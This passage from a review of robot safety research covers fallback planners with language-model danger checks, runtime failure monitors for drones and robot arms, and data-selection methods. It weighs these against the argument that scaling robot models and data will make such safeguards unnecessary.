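- The planner knows the robot's dynamics exactly, as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where u is the control action, and it knows the current state.
- Engineers have supplied recovery sets in which the robot can remain.
- The planner has a valid solution for at least one fallback at the start.
- The larger model answers within K steps.

Under these assumptions, the robot always satisfies its constraints and has at least one fallback available. If the model chooses a fallback, the robot is in the corresponding recovery set within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the planning horizon, and it stays there. The proof builds each step's recovery plan from the previous one by removing the action the robot has just taken and adding a final action that keeps it inside the recovery set. The new plan is also valid, so a robot that starts with a valid recovery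 plan always has one.

The theorem is weaker than the earlier one in some respects. It has no term for wind, and it assumes that the robot still knows where it is, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC was built for cases where the robot loses that information. It also guarantees only one remaining fallback in ordinary flight, which would leave the larger model little to choose from, so the planner in the simulations always kept at least two.

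Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP's planner in 500 simulated scenarios, each with four landing zones and a dangerous anomaly at a random time. The drone reached the language model's chosen zone in 100% of them. It did so in 23% with a version of Fallback-Safe MPC that ignored the model's response delay, and in 15% with a planner that looked for a recovery path only after the model responded.

The theorem predicts the 100%, since the simulation met its assumptions. The other planners' low scores are more informative because they show how quickly a landing zone can go out of reach. They aren't evidence against the original Fallback-Safe MPC, which starts its fallback at the alarm without waiting for a language model. A run counted as a success whenever the drone reached the chosen zone, whether or not that zone was a sensible choice.

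The guarantee covers reaching the chosen recovery set in time. It doesn't ensure that the fast check will raise the alarm needed to trigger the fallback plan, or that the larger model will choose well. Sinha and colleagues named the correctness of the model's choices as a subject for further work.

The guarantee also assumes that the model answers within a set time, which was hard to achieve with the best model they had. In hardware timings, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning averaged about 19 seconds per answer, nearly five times the simulation's planning horizon of 4 seconds. For the real drone they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 3.1 seconds but was less accurate at judging danger in the air-taxi test (77% against 90%). They set the limit at 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of 500 trial queries, and extended the planning horizon to 10 seconds. About one answer in 20 should therefore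 arrive late, although none did during the flights.

Faster models help with this. By 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini took 2.7 seconds to answer a similar safety question. But when a robot sends its questions over a network, the delay is never certain. A default fallback would be a natural remedy, because every fallback in the common plan is still within reach when time runs out. Sinha and colleagues left open how to choose the default.

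The real flights also tested the assumption of known dynamics. The planner's model left out *ground effect*, the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface, and the motion-capture system that tracked the drone had a blind spot above the alternative landing box. The drone jumped slightly upwards before it landed there. The jump did no harm, but the theorem does not account for ground effect or gaps in tracking.

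### FORTRESS: finding fallbacks on the spot

A fixed list of landing zones, like a fixed list of hazards, can fail in the open world. The car park may be full of people, or the usual roof may be on fire. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* with FORTRESS, which starts from a general description such as "empty flat roofs" and looks for places that fit it.

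FORTRESS does its slow computation before any alarm. A vision-language model marks possible landing points in the camera image, and the system stores their positions. Another model lists the kinds of danger to expect, such as people nearby or high temperatures. FORTRESS then compares embeddings of nearby objects with embeddings of those dangers, and treats an area as unsafe if the objects there are more similar to a danger than nearly all the known safe examples are. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the system only has to plan a path that avoids the unsafe areas and reaches a stored landing point.

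| Step on the real drone | When it happens | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find landing points | Before the alarm | 5.82 s |
| List possible dangers | Before the alarm | 3.68 to 15.65 s, depending on the model |
| Set the danger thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.91 to 5.43 s |
| Check an area for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and carried out a safe roof landing in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, something unsafe occupied every roof. On a real drone, it chose a garden roof and avoided others with a fire, a construction site and parked vehicles. Ganai and colleagues also tested the danger check with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The check accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder. With the best of three embedding models, the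 check had a balanced accuracy of 90% and missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions. Its balanced accuracy with the other two was 73% and 66%.

FORTRESS keeps only part of the earlier guarantees. Ganai and colleagues proved that the robot will reach its landing point and avoid the flagged areas if the planner finds a path with enough clearance and checks it at sufficiently close intervals, and if the robot follows that path within a known error and can remain safely at the end. The proof doesn't cover dangers that the embedding model fails to flag.

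More importantly, FORTRESS plans its path only after the alarm and does nothing beforehand to keep a fallback within reach. A drone halfway across the road may therefore be too far from every stored landing point. At 2.5 metres a second, it would also travel another 3.2 metres during the planning. Engineers could perhaps give FORTRESS's landing points to AESOP's planner as recovery sets, but Ganai and colleagues did not test this.

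They still wrote the general strategies by hand, and the unsafe areas have a fixed radius and don't move. The system can replan as things change. In one simulation, it switched from a ground landing to a roof landing when a skydiver was coming down over the original spot. But it doesn't predict how traffic or a spreading fire will develop.

### What a fallback means for a robot arm

Stopping isn't always safe for a robot arm holding something. An arm that freezes while pouring hot water keeps pouring, and one that lets go of a glass drops it. A recovery set for an arm would have to describe the objects as well as the arm. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark of 97 manipulation tasks, includes hazards that remain after a robot finishes its task, such as an unstable arrangement of objects, which can fall even when the arm is still.

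Writing down such a set requires knowing how each object will slide, tip or spill, which is much harder than defining "landed outside the road". Practical systems usually rely on recovery behaviours that engineers have tested. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to recognise from camera images which phase of a task a robot is in and whether something has gone wrong. When the monitor detects a failure, a separate program starts a predefined recovery.

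They tested it on a real two-armed robot that picks up a reel, passes it from one arm to the other and packs it into a tote. There were 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 (72% of all failures). It finished 35 trials and never started an unnecessary recovery.

This performance is useful for a packing job, where a person can pick up a dropped reel. It has no formal guarantee, and with only 18 failures, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 88%. Ajith and colleagues left conformal calibration to future work. Even with calibration, a bound on missed failures would not cover the two recoveries that started on time but didn't work.

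Researchers can also train an arm to recover. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a robot recovered in 60 of 80 attempts, up from 28, after 600 human demonstrations of recovery were added to its training. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to develop recovery skills from failures in a digital copy of the workspace. The agent asks a person for help when it needs to. These approaches raise the success rate but don't define a set of states in which the arm and its objects will stay safe.

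*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will happen after each possible action, to identify states from which a failure such as spilling a bag's contents is unavoidable. A learned fallback policy takes over before the robot arm reaches one of those states. But the world model can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model had no training data on a robot entering a certain failure region. It predicted that the robot would jump out of the region to safety, so the filter treated a dangerous state as safe and would not start the fallback.

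## Comparison with the view that more data and larger models will suffice

Monitors and fallbacks slow robots down, interrupt some runs that would have succeeded, and take a lot of engineering. Much of that effort would be unnecessary if a large enough model trained on enough data stopped failing. Several robotics groups are working towards such models, and their results from 2026 are the strongest challenge to Sinha's position.

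The scaling view combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Scale raises a robot's average success on the tasks it has practised.
- Scale lets a robot handle tasks and places that its training did not cover.
- Scale alone will make robots reliable enough to work unsupervised.

In 2022, Sinha and colleagues granted that models often cope best with distribution shift when engineers train larger models on larger, more diverse datasets and build in domain knowledge. Their later monitors rely on language models trained on internet-scale data. They also warned that collecting data with robots is costly and can bring diminishing returns. These papers do not respond to today's scaling advocates, so any comparison is a reconstruction, but it suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about reliability.

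### Success on practised tasks

The most impressive success rates come from GEN-1, a model that the robotics company Generalist announced in April 2026. Generalist trained the base model on half a million hours of data, none of it from robots and most of it from wearable devices on people doing everyday activities. It then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 |
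| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The step from no pretraining to GEN-0 is a cleaner test of scale than the step from GEN-0 to GEN-1, because GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Generalist says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a "system" than a model. Still, these are large gains from very little robot data.

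Generalist also reports a *scaling law*, a curve that predicts how performance changes with the amount of data. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the curve predicts a model's error in guessing the next action. That error isn't the same as failure at the task, because a small error can make a robot drop a glass, while a large one may be harmless if the robot has chosen another good route.

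A 99% success rate is enough for some jobs but not for others. A robot that folded a box every 12 seconds for eight hours would attempt 2,400 boxes and fail about 24 times, which a packing company could probably tolerate. A delivery drone that failed on one flight in a hundred would be too dangerous to fly over a city.

### Choosing data instead of only adding it

Sinha has also worked on improving policies, and this work gives a reason to doubt that more data always helps. In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to copy human demonstrations. Every demonstration may be a success, yet some teach habits that fail later. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimated how much each demonstration helps or harms the policy:

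1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it m times, and score each run R = 1 for a success or R = −1 for a failure.
3. Take each action a′ that the robot chose in a situation s′, and each step (s, a) of a demonstration. Estimate how much extra training weight on that step would raise the probability of a′. This is the *action influence*, A = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a).
4. Score the demonstration by adding up its influences over each run and averaging over the runs: (1/m) Σ (R/T) Σ A, where T is the number of steps in a run.
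5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and retrain.

In the formula for A, π is the policy, ℓ is its training loss on the demonstration step, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A is large when training on the demonstration step pushes the policy towards the action the policy took. So a demonstration scores well if it encouraged the actions in successful runs, and badly if it encouraged those in failed runs.

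In one test, a real robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up first. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID changed the mix of demonstrations, the success rate was 84 to 88%.

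In another test, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf. The policy had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, even when a second book lay on top and would fall. CUPID raised the policy's success rate from 44% to 84%. With only 25 runs per policy, the exact figures are uncertain, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Removing data doesn't always help. On one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. On another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

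CUPID requires running the policy in the conditions that matter. In the bin experiment, Agia and colleagues moved the weight, let the robot fail repeatedly, and only then corrected the data. A drone flying over a street would need protection during its first failures.

The same selected data also improved π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on these tasks. Large-scale pretraining had evidently not stopped brittle demonstrations from affecting π0. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes another way to handle poor data in a newer model. Its training examples carry labels for speed and quality, so the model can learn from a clumsy attempt without treating it as the standard to copy. The company found that merging all its data without such information gave poor results. Both methods use large datasets and depend on knowing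 which examples are good.

### New tasks and places

π0.7 is also the best evidence that scale extends to new settings. Physical Intelligence asked it to fold laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no laundry data from those arms. The model succeeded about as often as expert human operators using them for that task for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience of controlling robots.

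A test of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer went less well. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of this task. The company found only two loosely related episodes in its own data, both of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some data from a public dataset. Given one instruction, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it instructions for each step.

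Model size seems to have mattered less than varied data for π0.7, a robot model from Physical Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model has under five billion parameters, and the company credits the training recipe more than the architecture.

Roboticists disagree about how far this approach will go. In May 2025, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) held a closing debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the arguments. Daniela Rus argued that physics gives clean models of controlled environments, but that the assumptions behind these models fail outside those environments. Russ Tedrake described robots that learned to core and slice apples, and said that recovery behaviours that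 engineers once programmed by hand began to appear as the dataset grew.

In the debate that Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues wrote up in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that mathematical models and theory remain important. Kaelbling warned of systems "that work, until they suddenly don't", and Billard pointed out that real-world robot data is scarce while the variations in a task are endless. Animesh Garg favoured a hybrid approach, and Tedrake also conceded that robotics will probably need both data and models.

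Sinha's work doesn't belong neatly to either camp, since AESOP pairs a language model with a physics-based planner.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, tested generalisation in a much simpler way, by changing only the wording of instructions. They took ten simulated kitchen tasks that four policies could all complete and reworded each instruction in 13 ways, keeping the kitchen, objects and goals the same.

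| Policy | Success after rewording | Failures the monitor stopped | Successes it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 48% | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 |
| UniVLA | 81% | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 |
| π0.5 | 92% | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 |

The newer π0.5 did far better than OpenVLA, as a scaling advocate would expect. But OpenVLA-OFT, which is OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, did nearly as well as π0.5, so closing much of the gap doesn't require a larger model.

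The monitor in the last two columns, OGAM, tracks which objects in the image influence the policy's actions. It compares that pattern with a successful run of the same task, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. With π0.5, it typically stopped a failing run after 5 of its 20 seconds. The perfect score is based on 11 failures, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about a quarter. In most of the failures it missed with other policies, the robot attended to the right object but fumbled it. Darwish and colleagues ran everything in simulation, and they don't claim a guaranteed limit on false stops.

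They also combined the actions and objects of one kitchen scene into 87 new instructions, of which 24 were feasible. No policy, including π0.5, completed any of the 24. In about half of the 87 cases, OpenVLA carried out or attempted a task it had already learned. This sometimes created a hazard, as when it was told to "put the rack in the stove" and instead turned the stove on and left it on.

This failure is striking, but it is weaker evidence about scaling than it seems, because these policies had been fine-tuned on a handful of tasks, which may have taught them to ignore most of an instruction. Darwish and colleagues did not test π0.7, which Physical Intelligence built to follow new instructions. Their result still shows that a strong pretrained model can lose much of its generality by the time it is deployed on a particular robot. This matters commercially because Physical Intelligence's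 *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers customers models to fine-tune on their own data.

### More computing while the robot works

Sinha and his co-authors have used scale themselves to cope with unfamiliar inputs. A vision-language-action model usually proposes a single course of action for each camera image. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, a paper that Sinha co-wrote, had the robot consider several:

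1. OpenVLA proposes a few actions.
2. The system takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should be open, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the proposed movements.
3. It draws more candidates from that distribution, which is much cheaper than asking OpenVLA for each one.
4. A *verifier*, a second model with 7 billion parameters, scores the candidates, and the robot carries out the best.

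Kwok and colleagues trained the verifier on 20 million automatically generated comparisons between two actions. The action closer to what a human demonstrator had done counted as the better one.

They also found a scaling law for the number of candidates, k. With a perfect verifier, the error in the chosen action is roughly e = a·k^b, where a and b are fitted constants and b is negative. Choosing from 10,000 candidates cut OpenVLA's error by 59%. If the law holds from the first candidate onwards, each tenfold increase in k cuts the error by about 20%, so further gains soon require much more computation. A real robot would gain less because it could not check candidates against the demonstrator's action, as a perfect verifier does.

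On four tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, a real robot arm succeeded in 60% of trials with RoboMonkey and 35% with OpenVLA alone. Each method had only 40 trials, so the true gain could be from a few percentage points to more than 40. The robot took about 0.65 seconds to choose among 16 candidate actions, which is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

RoboMonkey partly supports the scaling view, since more computation and more synthetic data both improved the results. It also supports the idea of having one model check another. But the robot still failed in 40% of the trials, and the system has no safe response to failure because its verifier always picks a candidate, even when all of them are bad.

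### Reliability without supervision

In their 2026 announcements, Generalist, Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind don't claim that scale alone will make robots safe to leave unsupervised. Generalist comes closest, saying that GEN-1 has reached "production-level" success rates on some tasks and that it expects each new generation to master harder ones. But it also says that success rates fell short of 99% on some of the tasks it tried, and that some tasks would need rates above 99% to be useful.

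Google DeepMind's approach is much closer to Sinha's. Its Gemini Robotics 2 includes one model that controls the robot's movements and another that plans and supervises. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a "multi-layered approach" that combines traditional physical safety measures with AI safeguards. A new benchmark tests whether the supervising model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes this model stopping a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and letting it resume when the area is clear.

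The disagreement is about how much of a robot's reliability must come from separate safeguards, and for how long. Demonstrations can't easily settle it, because measuring rare failures takes so many trials. If a robot completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human intervention. If that streak was typical, the upper limit for GEN-1 is about one intervention in 600 runs. To show a rate below one in 100,000, Generalist would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to cover the lighting, objects and accidents of ordinary use.

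Driverless cars have come much closer to providing that kind of evidence. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). Yet California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after they had repeatedly driven into active work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three had entered a construction closure on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

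Work zones make up a small share of all miles, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent average record. Cars in one fleet also tend to share software, so a weakness in one is likely to affect many. Sinha and colleagues described this problem with averages in 2022.

However, Waymo's record doesn't favour either side on the role of scale. The crash figures are for whole cars and don't separate the contribution of learned models from that of sensors, safety software and limits on where the cars drive. It is also unclear whether the work zones differed from the cars' training data.

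### Objections from the scaling side

One objection is that safeguards become less worthwhile as policies improve. OGAM stopped 16 of π0.5's 130 runs, and 5 of those stops were needless. If a better policy failed in only 1% of runs and the monitor still stopped about 4% of the runs that would have succeeded, then in 1,000 runs it would stop about 10 failures and 40 successes, so about four in five stops would be needless.

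The monitor would still be worthwhile if an average failure did more than about four times as much harm as a needless stop, assuming that stopping prevents the failure's harm. That is easily true of a car near pedestrians but often false of a robot folding T-shirts. A second check on each alarm, like AESOP's, would reduce needless stops, but the objection is still a good reason to leave monitors off some robots.

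Another objection is that general models will overtake anything engineers design by hand. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. By the fifth attempt, it had painted a very good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. A few years ago, engineers would have expected to build a special system for that.

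This objection has less force against Sinha's safeguards than it may seem, because they already rely on general models for their most important judgements. A better language model would improve AESOP's judgements of danger, and a better vision-language model would help FORTRESS find landing sites. The parts still made by hand mostly specify what the robot must avoid, which somebody has to decide however capable the model is. Generalist similarly says that success depends on the user, and on what a robot should not do.

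The most serious objection is that capable robots will learn to recover without a separate fallback. When GEN-1 knocks a washer out of position while sorting car parts, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to adjust its grip, or use its other hand. Generalist says such behaviour is well outside the training data. For robot arms, learned recovery may be more practical than specifying recovery sets by hand.

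Improvised recovery works less well when the robot doesn't recognise a problem in time. For example, a car may be fooled by traffic lights on a truck, or a drone may notice a tree too late to avoid it. Generalist itself warns that improvised behaviour can be a liability, and its announcement gives no figure for how often these recoveries succeed.
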